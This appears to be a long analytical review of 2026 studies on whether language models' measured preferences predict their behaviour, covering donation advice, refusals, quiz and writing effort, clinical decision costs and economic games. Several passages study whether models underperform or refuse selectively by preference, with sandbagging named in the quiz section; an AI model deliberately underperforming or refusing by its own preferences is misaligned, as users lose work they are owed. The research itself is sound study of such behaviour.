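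The forecasting model also affects how much weight stated preferences get. Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar accuracy. But when the forecaster had both a person's instructions and their past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude's predictions matched the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4's 49%.

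## Experiments that carry measured preferences into different tasks

Ellis and Huang used choices between lotteries to predict more choices between lotteries. In such a test, the new choices share almost everything with the old ones, including any bias towards the first option. A transfer experiment changes the task, the wording and the form of the answer, and only the preference is supposed to stay the same.

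Transfer also requires a link between the preference and the new behaviour. Suppose the purchasing agent has always ordered from A rather than B, and now also writes to suppliers to negotiate prices. We can't predict whether it will write a more persuasive letter to A from the value it places on a saved day, because the ordering record contains no rule that connects a supplier's utility with the quality of a letter. In the logit model, the agent could have high choice precision when it orders and zero precision when it writes.

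### From a ranking to advice about donations

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured the preferences of five leading language models, then looked for effects of those preferences in three kinds of task (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*). They call the models A to E, and their published prompts use a placeholder in place of the kind of entity the models ranked.

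They measured the preferences in two ways. For all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities, they asked each model five times which of the two had the more positive impact on the world, alternating the order, and converted the answers into Elo scores. They also had the models rank 36 of the entities from best to worst for the world. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model. When the models sorted the same 36 entities alphabetically using both methods, the results agreed almost perfectly, so the models could handle both formats.

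Slama and colleagues then posed as a user who had won the lottery. In one version, the user had $1,000 and asked which of two entities should get it. In the other, the user had $100,000 and asked how to divide it among a list of entities. If a model declined to answer, the program repeated the question up to 100 times, and the researchers measured refusal by the number of attempts. The table shows how strongly each result correlated with the model's pairwise ranking, and includes a quiz discussed below. In the refusal rows, a positive figure means the model refused more often for entities it ranked low.

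| Compared with the pairwise ranking | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the whole list | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Donation to one of two entities | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Division of a lump sum | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Refusals, donation questions | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy, quiz questions | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
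| Refusals, quiz questions | no refusals | no refusals | 0.69 | −0.54 | 0.23 |

The rankings predicted the donation advice extremely well, but the donation questions hardly differ from the preference questions. A model that rates one entity's impact above another's will naturally recommend it to a donor, whether or not the model prefers that entity. The lump-sum prompt even asked for more money to go to "more useful" entities. The form of the question may matter more than its subject, because the pairwise ranking agreed better with pairwise donation advice than with the model's ranking of a list by nearly the same standard. This comparison is rough, since the list had only half the entities.

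Refusals are less directly related to the original question, because a model that declines isn't naming a favourite. All five models still refused more often when an entity ranked low, and disproportionately often when both did. The models' explanations would not have revealed this pattern. Model B cited neutrality in 92% of its 96,614 refusals, while C, D and E mostly called the donation a personal decision.

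The correlations for refusals are based on averages for each entity. For individual questions, the scores of the two entities explained only 5 to 31% of the variation in the number of attempts. A forecaster could therefore predict which entities would provoke more refusals, but could say little about how the model would respond to a particular request.

### Answering quiz questions for a favoured cause

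In the next experiment, the user asked for help with a quiz question from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. A correct answer would win the user $1,000, which the user promised to donate to a named entity. If a model tries harder for entities it prefers, its accuracy should rise with the entity's rank.

Accuracy rose with rank in models B and C, fell slightly in D, and showed no reliable relation to rank in A and E. Slama and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence of generalisation. They found the same pattern on a second set of 3,270 questions, so the differences between models are unlikely to be due to chance.

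Model C's correlation of 0.64 is a rank correlation, which measures how regularly accuracy rises with preference, not how far. Model C answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred ones, a difference of about 64 correct answers in 9,427. The pattern is visible only because each entity's accuracy is an average over thousands of answers, and someone forecasting a single answer could ignore the entity. A revised abstract by Slama and colleagues puts the differences in both B and C at under 1 percentage point and clarifies that the study did not directly measure sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

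Models B and C also did better when the prompt named any entity than when it named none, even when the prompt without an entity stressed how much was at stake. Whether the prompt named an entity may have affected performance more than which entity it named.

The refusals are harder to forecast. Model D refused more donation questions about entities it ranked low but more quiz questions on behalf of entities it ranked high, although its ranking was the same in both tasks. A forecaster who extrapolated from the donation questions would have predicted the opposite of what happened in the quiz.

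Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools: 53 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 hacking exercises from Cybench. Each model worked on behalf of its five favourite and five least favourite entities, with five attempts per task and entity. None of the models performed significantly better for its favourites.

The study could easily have missed a small difference here, as Slama and colleagues acknowledge. Each model made 1,325 attempts at GAIA tasks for its favourites and as many for the others. On Cybench, it made 400 for each group. If about 80% of attempts succeed and we treat them as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points for GAIA and 2.8 for Cybench. Neither comparison would have detected an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

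### Writing for a prize

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman wanted a task in which a model can visibly do better or worse. According to Ackerman, they first tried standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding, but even strongly urging the models to try hard did not raise their scores. So in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, they instead had the models write persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals and incident postmortems (reports on what went wrong in a technical failure), and translate passages from Chinese into English.

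Each of the seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains. Three domains concerned saving the lives of people of a given religion, people of a given country, and animals, respectively. The fourth consisted of government policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a Thurstonian utility function to each model's choices in each domain. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices well and almost always rose with the number of lives saved.

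The models then wrote entries for imaginary competitions. In each prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of the model's ranking in one and the bottom third in the other. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, ranked saving 60 giraffes near the top of the animal domain and saving one jellyfish near the bottom.

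Three other language models judged 8,400 such pairs of texts. The judges saw each pair in both orders, without the competition prompt, and could declare a tie. The table shows how often they preferred the first-named version in this comparison and three others. It excludes ties, so 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
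| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Request for effort or no request | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

The average for high-ranked outcomes has a 95% interval of 48.7 to 53.6%, which includes 50%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not produce one.

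### What the other three comparisons rule out

The first row of the table would be hard to interpret alone, because the models might always write as well as they can, or the judges might be unable to tell good texts from slightly better ones. The request for effort rules out both possibilities. The cause was the same in both prompts, a healthcare project at a children's hospital, but one prompt ended by urging the model to do its very best. The judges preferred the texts from that prompt in 25 of the 28 combinations. The request also lengthened postmortems by 66 words on average, while a high-ranked outcome added fewer than two.

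One reader nevertheless suggested that the models were already performing at their limit. Ackerman replied that the request for effort easily beat the baseline, while a high-ranked outcome did not improve on it. In Zhou and Ackerman's direct comparison, the judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome over the baseline text 48.6% of the time.

A request for effort is an instruction, though, and models are trained to follow instructions. The role comparison is subtler, because calling a model a "world-class" essayist instead of a "skilled" one doesn't ask it to try harder. The judges could still see the difference, most clearly in essays, so even a one-word hint in the prompt can affect writing quality.

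Neither comparison varies the cause, so the models might have ignored the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman also tested harmful causes, picking ones that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, and removed outright refusals before judging. The remaining texts were worse than those written for a competition with no sponsor. So the models do process the consequence, and it can change how well they write.

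A model trained to resist harmful requests may write worse whenever a harmful cause appears in its prompt, without weighing the consequences of winning. The ranked outcomes don't raise this problem. The comparison with harmful causes therefore shows that the models read the sentence about the sponsor, but not that they would respond to a reward they prefer.

### A ranking and a motive

An agent can rank one outcome above another, and pick it when it has to compare the two, without having a motive to bring it about. It is natural to infer the motive from the ranking because people will often work harder for an outcome they prefer.

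To see what the inference requires, suppose an agent does work for outcomes. Let U be how much better the prize is than no prize, let p(e) be the probability of winning with effort e, and let c(e) be the cost of that effort to the agent. It chooses e to maximise

p(e) × U − c(e)

Suppose an agent writes an essay to win a prize with utility U. A routine essay wins 40% of the time and a careful one wins 60%, but the extra care lowers the agent's utility by 1. Care raises the agent's expected utility from the prize by 0.2 × U, so it is worthwhile only when U is more than 5. The agent will take care for a prize worth 10 but not for one worth 2. It won't take care for a prize worth 1 or a prize worth 4, even though it would always choose the prize worth 4 over the prize worth 1. Predicting its effort therefore requires knowing how much care improves the chance of winning and how much it lowers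 the agent's utility, as well as the utilities of the prizes.

A second agent ranks the same outcomes in the same order but sets its effort according to what the prompt seems to call for. U does not affect how well it writes, so offering it a prize will not change the quality of its writing. Pairwise comparisons of outcomes could not distinguish the two agents.

The fitted utilities are also less informative about U than they look. Zhou and Ackerman set the average utility in each domain to zero, so the numbers don't show whether an outcome is better than nothing. They also collected the choices at a temperature of 0, at which a model always gives its most likely answer, even if it has only a slight preference for it. A large difference in fitted utility may therefore show only that one outcome is regularly chosen over the others, not that it is strongly preferred. The utilities can predict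 held-out choices accurately even if the preferences are too weak to affect anything else.

If the models resembled the first agent and some of the prizes were valuable enough, larger differences in utility should lead to larger differences in quality. Zhou and Ackerman found no such trend. The judges preferred the high-ranked side 49.6% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the smallest difference in utility and 57.3% in the tenth with the largest, but the figures in between rose and fell irregularly. Ackerman attributes the 57.3% to policies, where the models seem to have written worse for proposals they disliked rather than better for those they liked. That would resemble the effect of harmful causes. The models did not write better texts when the prize was saving 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake, although Zhou and Ackerman can't exclude an effect at higher utilities.

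They conclude that coherent choices between outcomes should not count as evidence that those outcomes motivate a model, and that undesirable preferences found this way are not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion follows from their results. The second is true for a model's effort on tasks like these, but the donation experiment shows that a ranking can affect behaviour without motivating the model. A model that recommends one entity over another influences where a donor's money goes, even if it would write equally good essays for both.

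Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects in their study. Strong training to be helpful may make models do the task well whoever benefits. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text, which are enough to produce a stable ranking but not to direct behaviour. If the first explanation is right, preferences might still affect behaviour in a model with less of this training, or in situations where it is unclear what would be helpful. If the second is right, they might have little effect anywhere. Slama and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but they did not vary the training.

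A reader asked Ackerman whether the link between preferences and effort might exist in models that have only learned to predict text. He said that he and Zhou had tested only models with further training, and that he saw no reason to expect the others to be better at acting on their preferences. Another reader asked how people would behave in the same competitions. Ackerman agreed that a human comparison would be useful but said it was beyond the project's budget. Without one, it is hard to say how much better the texts should have been, since people might not write a noticeably better essay for a stranger's sponsor either.

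### Whether the models believe in the sponsor

A model may also do nothing for a prize because it doesn't expect to receive it. If the agent in the example thinks there is only a 10% chance that the sponsor is real, the prize has to be worth 50 instead of 5 to justify extra care. Choosing between imaginary outcomes doesn't require believing in the sponsor, so an agent that does work for outcomes could rank them clearly and still ignore the competition.

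A reader raised this objection, arguing that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful causes appeared in exactly the same kind of prompt and did change the models' writing. Ackerman also cited assessments by two other language models, which found that the models' written reasoning, in the runs that included it, rarely showed suspicion and much more often took the scenario at face value.

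The second answer is stronger. If harmful material makes a model write worse whether or not anyone will really fund the cause, the effect of harmful causes is weak evidence about belief. The written reasoning is more direct evidence, although a model may have doubts it doesn't write down. Ackerman accepts that the same experiment on the most advanced models would need careful prompt design.

One suggestion for making the scenario more realistic was to have a student ask for help with learning a topic and mention that passing the class could lead to a career saving giant pandas. Ackerman replied that a more elaborate story can also hint at what the experimenter wants, and that models are likely to act on the hint. A reward that the experimenter can deliver within the conversation might work better. For instance, Wang and colleagues' models could start at once on the task they had picked, and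 an experimenter could give a model its favourite task only if it did an earlier piece of work well.

### How small an effect could be

The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs, leaving 3,865 for the main result. At the upper end of the interval, the high-ranked side would win 53.6% of these and lose 46.4%. With ties included, its lead would be about 3 in every 100 pairs. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect on quality, but not one as small as model C's on BoolQ.

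If there is a small effect, it is most likely in grant abstracts, where the judges preferred the high-ranked side 53.8% of the time (interval 49.5 to 58.3%). The high-ranked abstracts were 4.7 words longer on average, while a request for effort added 14.4 words. Zhou and Ackerman compared many features of the texts for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes, and no difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

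They also tried other kinds of task, including LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The models solved 57.7% of the problems with a high-ranked outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with none. If asking for effort can't raise scores on such problems, a preferred outcome is unlikely to, so these results add little to those from the writing tasks. The same may apply to the quiz and the longer tasks in Slama and colleagues' study, which did not compare the models' results with and without a request for effort.

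### Models that report their own motivation

One reader thought that earlier research had already found preferences that drive behaviour, and cited a paper on motivation. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of many tasks. The tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion. When asked twice, the models gave similar ratings, with an average correlation of 0.88.

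In separate sessions, the models were prompted to choose between two tasks and carry out the one they picked. They tended to choose the task they had rated higher. In a logit of these choices, the coefficient on the rating difference was above 0.016 per point for every model. At 0.016, a task rated 50 points higher has a 69% chance of being chosen. Nahum and colleagues stopped the models before they began the chosen task, so this part of the study covers choices but not effort.

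In other sessions, the models simply did each task, and a language model graded the results for effort and quality. The ratings given beforehand correlated with overall performance at 0.33 and with apparent effort at 0.31. At first sight, this contradicts Zhou and Ackerman, since a stated attitude did predict how well the models worked.

Ackerman replied that his experiment keeps the task the same and varies only what success would bring, while Nahum and colleagues compare different tasks. A model's rating of a task may partly forecast how well it will do. The data support this reading, since the tasks included physical actions and requests that a model might refuse, and models explained their low ratings with words such as "illegal" and "unethical" as well as "tedious". Ratings of the models' mastery and fear of a task also predicted their overall motivation. A low rating can therefore mean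 that a model can't or won't do a task properly, which would produce the correlation even if motivation had no effect on effort.

The ratings are useful to a forecaster either way, though a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in performance. A forecaster might also get much of the information without asking the model, because the category of a task, such as coding or repetitive work, explained 68% of the variation in the ratings. Nahum and colleagues do not report whether the ratings predict performance better than the category does.

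Another part of their study is closer to Zhou and Ackerman's design. They put a sentence in front of an unchanged task, such as a promise of $1,000 for completing it successfully. The promise raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose the task over another. But the effects of this and most other encouraging sentences on effort and performance varied from model to model. Threatening the loss of money worked better than promising a gain in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, and consistently led to longer answers.

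Discouraging sentences had a more reliable effect, making every model's work worse. One included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which are close to an instruction not to try. Like Zhou and Ackerman's request for effort, this sentence may have changed the models' work because they follow instructions, without changing how much they valued the result.

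## Experiments that estimate preferences together with beliefs and errors

An agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well as its preferences, and a choice alone doesn't show how much each contributed. For example, an agent may ignore a prize it would like to win because it doubts that the prize's sponsor exists.

Suppose a program has to say whether a patient is ill and cannot put off the answer. It believes the patient is ill with probability p. A missed case costs M and a false alarm costs F, so ruling out the illness has an expected cost of p × M and diagnosing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. A program that minimises expected cost diagnoses the illness only if

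M / F ≥ (1 − p) / p

If a program diagnoses an illness when the probability of illness is 0.3, it must weigh a missed case at least 2.33 times as heavily as a false alarm. If it actually believed the probability was 0.1, the ratio must be at least 9. Both accounts rationalise the diagnosis, but they give different forecasts. Suppose a reliable test puts the next patient's probability at 0.2, so a diagnosis requires a ratio of at least 4. A program with a ratio of 3 will rule out the illness, and one with a ratio of 9 will diagnose it.

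An analyst can deal with this by measuring the agent's beliefs separately, or by telling the agent everything it needs to know, which leaves little room for differences in belief. Researchers have tried both with language models.

### Fitting the costs of a wrong diagnosis

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured the beliefs of language models. They described patients to GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models had to judge whether a patient had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, a fever, or colic (in crying infants). In one conversation, the researchers asked the model for the probability of the condition. In another, they gave it the same description and asked whether it could make a decision and which answer it would choose if it had to. They counted "no"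 to the first question as a deferral.

Deferring adds a third cost, D. If F is 1, M is 4 and D is 0.5, a program that minimises expected cost diagnoses the illness when p is above 0.5, rules it out when p is below 0.125, and defers in between. To infer the costs from the decisions, Yamin and colleagues used the reported probabilities as beliefs and fitted a logit to each model's decisions on each clinical problem. Since a logit cannot separate the size of the costs from the choice precision, only the ratios M/F and D/F can be interpreted.

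To test how well a set of costs describes a model, the researchers worked out the lowest-cost action in each case and counted how often the model had taken it. They did this for the fitted costs and for the costs the models gave when asked. They also added information to the decision prompt and fitted the costs again. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the lowest-cost action.

| Costs used | GPT-5, high effort | GPT-5, minimal effort | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
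|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported, for the condition in general | 58.0% | 24.2% | 41.2% | 54.8% |
| Self-reported, for the particular patient | 57.9% | 28.0% | 32.4% | 60.4% |
| Fitted, original prompt | 74.6% | 82.2% | 73.1% | 61.3% |
| Fitted, prompt includes the model's own probability | 100.0% | 86.9% | 94.5% | 85.0% |
| Fitted, prompt includes the true probability | 99.2% | 89.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
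| Fitted, prompt states the costs to use | 77.3% | 77.4% | 73.7% | 76.7% |

With the original prompt, the fitted costs match 61 to 82% of decisions, while the self-reported costs match 24 to 60%. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models cannot reliably describe the costs behind their own decisions. But the researchers asked what the costs *should* be in a system for supporting doctors, which is not quite the same as asking what costs the models' own decisions reflect. A model could give a sensible answer about hospital policy and still defer far more often than that policy implies.

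The averages also hide large differences between the clinical problems. For GPT-5 with minimal effort, the fitted costs match 98.6% of the diabetes decisions and the self-reported costs match none. Yamin and colleagues note that in some settings the models almost always deferred. In those settings, predicting "always defer" would also work well, so a high match is weak evidence that the model weighs one error against another. For Llama, the costs it reported for each particular patient match more decisions than the fitted costs do in three of the four problems. This can happen because the fit maximises the overall probability of the observed decisions, not the number of exact matches.

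Putting the model's own probability into the prompt raises the match to between 85 and 100%. One likely reason is that the models' beliefs are unsteady. When Yamin and colleagues asked for the same probability repeatedly, the answers typically differed by about 0.1. A model might report 0.45 in one conversation and act on 0.55 in the next, which changes the decision if its threshold is 0.5. With the number in the prompt, the analyst and the model use the same probability. The decision also becomes easier, because a model could match perfectly by never deferring and answering "yes" whenever the number exceeds one half. The fitted preferences would then weigh the two errors equally.

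### Whether the reported probability guides the decision

The accuracy of the fitted costs depends on the accuracy of the reported beliefs, though random errors seem to have little effect. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the median cost ratios for the original prompt changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports changed them by less than 2%. A systematic error would have a larger effect, as the ratios of 2.33 and 9 show, and adding random noise doesn't test for one.

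An earlier paper by the same group, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), develops two tests of whether a reported probability could be the belief behind an agent's decisions. Neither test requires the analyst to know the costs.

The first test checks whether the reported probability reflects all the agent's information about the patient. Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and diagnoses illness in 50 of them. If 0.3 reflects all its information, about 15 of those 50 should be ill. If 25 are ill, the model's decisions distinguish between ill and healthy patients who received the same report. If 0.3 were the model's belief about each patient, no preferences over diagnostic outcomes could explain this, no matter how much randomness the analyst allowed in its choices.

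The second test checks whether the belief guides the action. As the reported probability rises, the agent's choices should shift towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill. The first test alone is not enough, because an agent that reports and acts at random passes it.

Both tests assume that utility depends only on the action and the patient's condition. Without this assumption, an analyst could rationalise any decisions by giving the agent a separate utility function for each patient, and would not need to attribute beliefs to the agent. These utility functions would be much like the degenerate rewards that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

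In the same kind of clinical task, Yamin and colleagues found that the reports left out some information that the models' decisions revealed, though the gap was small for the strongest models. But a model could pass both tests and still report a probability of 0.3 whenever it acts on a belief of 0.1. If it overstates all its beliefs by a fixed rule, so that a higher belief always produces a higher report, its reports contain the same information as its beliefs, and its decisions still change with the reports. Such reports can be good enough for forecasting decisions of the same kind, but they could mislead a forecaster who wants to know how the model will respond to a probability from another source.

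### Forecasting what a prompt will change

If beliefs and costs are separate parts of the agent, an analyst should be able to change one, keep the other fixed, and predict the new decisions. Predicting new decisions is a harder test than matching decisions already made. Yamin and colleagues ran this test by changing the prompt in two ways. One change set the costs the model should use, and the other supplied the true probability, which they estimated from patient records or from networks specified by clinicians.

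They forecast the percentage by which each change would reduce the total cost of the model's decisions:

reduction = 100 × (cost before − cost after) / cost before

Suppose a model defers on 100 patients, 50 with a 0.9 probability of illness each and 50 with a 0.1 probability each. Under the costs used above (F = 1, M = 4, D = 0.5), deferring on all of them has a total cost of 50. A program that used those costs to make its decisions would diagnose the first group, at an expected cost of 5, and rule out the illness in the second, at an expected cost of 20. The forecast is therefore that the total cost would fall by 50%, from 50 to 25.

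Yamin and colleagues made such forecasts for each combination of model, clinical problem and set of costs, and correlated them with the actual reductions. They then repeated the calculation using costs fitted to the decisions the models made after the prompt changed.

| Change to the prompt | Correlation, using the original fitted costs | Correlation, using costs fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
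| States the costs to use | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Supplies the true probability | −0.26 | 0.75 |

The forecasts for stated costs were useful but rough. Their correlation of 0.56 means they accounted for about 31% of the variation. Models often adopted the stated costs only partly, or overshot them. The fitted cost ratios moved away from the stated ones in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high effort and 25% with minimal effort, and this happened most often with DeepSeek.

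The forecasts for true probabilities failed. The negative correlation may not mean much, because the points are not independent (the same decisions enter the calculation once for every set of costs). But there is no sign that the forecasts could be used to identify where better information would help.

Yamin and colleagues found that supplying a probability also changed the fitted costs. The models deferred less, as if deferring had a higher cost. This also happened when the supplied number was the model's own estimate, which should have added no information. The wording of the question may partly explain the change. A model that has just read an estimate has more reason to answer "yes" when asked whether it can make a decision, even if its preferences about errors are unchanged.

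The correlations of 0.91 and 0.75 measure how well the decisions can be explained after they have been observed. Suppose the model in the example does diagnose the 50 patients at 0.9 but still defers on the 50 at 0.1. Its decisions cost 5 + 25 = 30, a reduction of 40% instead of 50%. An analyst can explain this by raising the fitted cost of a missed case from 4 to 6, because ruling out the illness at 0.1 then costs 0.6, more than the 0.5 for deferring. The revised model gives a reduction of exactly 40%, but the analyst needed the new decisions to arrive at a cost of 6.

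Three costs cannot reproduce every possible pattern of decisions over many patients, so the high correlations with the refitted costs mean that the models' decisions after the change still resembled the pursuit of some goal. The refitted costs also show that much of the error in the first set of forecasts came from assuming that a model would adopt the stated costs completely. To forecast a model's response to a set of costs it has not seen, an analyst could fit its costs after several such prompts and use them to estimate how far it usually moves towards the stated values.

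### Knowing better and acting worse

An agent may also have a correct belief and fail to act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies this in a grid world, where the researchers know every state and the best action in each. They analysed 3,194 moves from 200 runs by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In three cases they examined, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the way was blocked. A preference for one square over another would not explain such a move, so an explanation based only on preferences would have to assume that the model likes hitting walls.

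The researchers also used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a value for each state from the model's moves. These values predicted 29.2% of held-out moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after reasoning. Guessing would predict 25% if the model could move in four directions. The same kind of value function recovered the structure of the task much better when fitted to an optimal planner's moves, so the method is not the only reason for the low accuracy.

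*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) reports similar results from card games. It tests whether language models choose the best response to their own stated beliefs about hidden information. Where a model's action depended on the state of the game, agreement between the action and that best response was 19 percentage points above chance for a Qwen model, 17 points above for a Mistral model and 4 points below for an OLMo model. Working out OLMo's best move from its stated beliefs would therefore not have helped a forecaster predict its actual move.

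### Adding five kinds of error

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate an agent's errors along with its preferences. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games, each lasting one to five rounds. In each round, the model and a scripted partner both receive 10 tokens and choose a number from 0 to 10.

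- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor but also pays the partner, and together they gain.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players risk losing part of the tokens they keep unless their joint contributions reach a threshold.
- In the common-pool dilemma, the number is the effort a player puts into extracting a shared resource. Too much effort lowers the return for both players and can exhaust the resource.

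The prompt gives the partner's rule, such as "copy the other player's last move", and describes how each choice affects the environment. The model therefore doesn't have to guess what the partner will do, which removes one of the beliefs that could be mistaken for a preference. The model may still misread or ignore the prompt.

The utility function is

U = [m × ((1 − a) × X + a × Y) − q × |X − Y| + e × E] / 10

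X is the model's total earnings, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental outcome. The weight on money is m, and a is the share of m given to the partner's money. The weight q measures dislike of inequality, or a liking for it if q is negative, and e is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of m, q and e add up to 1.

Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the model and pays the partner 0.8, so that contributing it costs the model 0.4. Leaving aside inequality and the environment, the model should contribute if 0.8 × a is more than 0.4 × (1 − a), which is true when a is above one third. As with the purchasing agent's choice between suppliers, a single choice only sets a limit on the preference. To narrow it down, Abels and colleagues varied the returns, the players' initial earnings and the environmental stakes over 500 scenarios for each game.

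Five further parameters describe how the model departs from maximising U:

- *Precision* is the choice precision of the logit.
- *Discounting* reduces the weight of later rounds.
- *Short planning* is the probability, written ω, that it considers only the current round.
- *Repetition* makes its previous action more attractive, or less so if the parameter is negative.
- *Lapses* are choices made at random with probability ε, whatever the consequences.

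The probability of an action is then

P = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full + ω × P_one] + ε / 11

P_full is the probability of the action when the model plans over all remaining rounds, and P_one is the probability when it plans over only the current round. Both include the effects of precision and repetition, but discounting affects only P_full. If P_full is 0.6 and P_one is 0.1 for a contribution of 5, and ω is 0.2 and ε is 0.11, the model should contribute 5 with probability 0.46.

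Abels and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate all the parameters together, with priors that favour an agent that plans fully and rarely makes mistakes. A low contribution can mean that the model gives little weight to its partner's interests or that it doesn't plan for the partner's response in the next round. The varying lengths of the games help to separate these explanations, since planning can't matter in the last round. But they acknowledge that the ambiguity between preferences and planning remains, as it does throughout inverse reinforcement learning. Their estimates also depend on U containing the right motives.

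### Concern for the partner in menus and in games

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 standard or newly designed instruments for measuring preferences, with 220 menus in all. In some, the models divide money with a passive recipient, and in others they choose between money and a donation to an environmental cause. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to these answers, but modelled errors only through precision and lapses because each choice is separate from the others.

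Without instructions about what to value, the models seemed to put weight on others' payoffs in the menus but not in the games. The menu estimates of *a* were about one half for all three models, meaning that a token for the recipient counted as much as a token for the model. In every game, *a* was close to zero. In the contribution example, the menu estimates predict that the model contributes, whereas the game estimates imply that it keeps its tokens.

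Poor planning could make a generous agent look selfish, so Abels and colleagues compared predicted and actual outcomes in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than the preferences from the menus predicted. The gap was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game.

The weight on the environment was also lower in the games, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the environmental outcomes differ. In the menus, the outcome is money for a non-profit organisation or for retiring emission permits, while in the games it is a number of experimental units. A model may reasonably put more weight on the money. The tokens for another player are more similar across the two settings, but the recipient in the menus is passive, while the partner in the games makes choices and earns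 tokens too.

### Preferences assigned by a persona

Earlier experiments had to use a language model's existing preferences or train new ones. Abels and colleagues instead assigned preferences through the prompt. They wrote 24 personas, each describing what to value, such as one's own earnings, equality, the environment or a mixture. One persona valued nothing, and the other 23 correspond to specific weights in the utility function. The prompts described the priorities in words, so the model had to infer what they implied for its choices.

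The estimated weights broadly followed the assigned ones, with correlations of 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the menus. However, many of the personas are extreme, so telling the extremes apart is almost enough to produce a high correlation. Intermediate weights were harder to distinguish. Across the games, the average estimated weight on money was 0.47 for personas assigned one third and 0.48 for those assigned one half.

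A persona can also produce the intended preferences in one task and not in another. The persona that cares only about the environment should have an e of 1. On average, its estimated e was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.95 in the menus and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. An agent with a weight of 0.42 on the environment and the rest on money would give up a unit of environmental benefit for 0.73 tokens, although the persona's instructions exclude such trades.

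The models may still have followed the instructions there. In the common-pool dilemma, extracting less will often earn more money as well as protect the resource, so the same choice can fit either motive. When choices don't separate the two motives, the estimate depends more on the prior, which has an average e of one third. Abels and colleagues list weak separation between the weights as one possible cause of such departures, along with errors in their model and differences in how the language models apply the instructions.

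### Predicting new scenarios and other games

For the held-out test, Abels and colleagues fitted the parameters to three quarters of a game's scenarios and predicted choices in the rest. They compared the full model with several simpler ones. One assumed that the agent had exactly the preferences in its persona and pursued them without error. Another kept the persona's preferences but fitted the five errors. A third fitted the preferences but assumed no errors.

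The full model generally predicted better than all of these. The comparison with the second, which fixed the preferences and fitted the errors, is the most informative, because a model that allows no errors is easy to beat under log loss. Abels and colleagues set the precision of their perfect agents to 10,000. If an action is worth just 0.01 less than the best, this gives it a probability of about exp(−100), and choosing it once adds about 100 to the total log loss. The full model also predicted better than the second in every game, which suggests that the models' departures from their personas were regular enough to help predict choices in new scenarios.

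The transfer test used all the parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. These predictions were compared with those of a perfect agent that had the persona's preferences. The transferred parameters usually predicted the agent's choice at least as often as the perfect agent did. Every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma improved accuracy. Accuracy fell modestly for Qwen in a transfer from another game to the common-pool dilemma, and for Muse in the transfer from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game.

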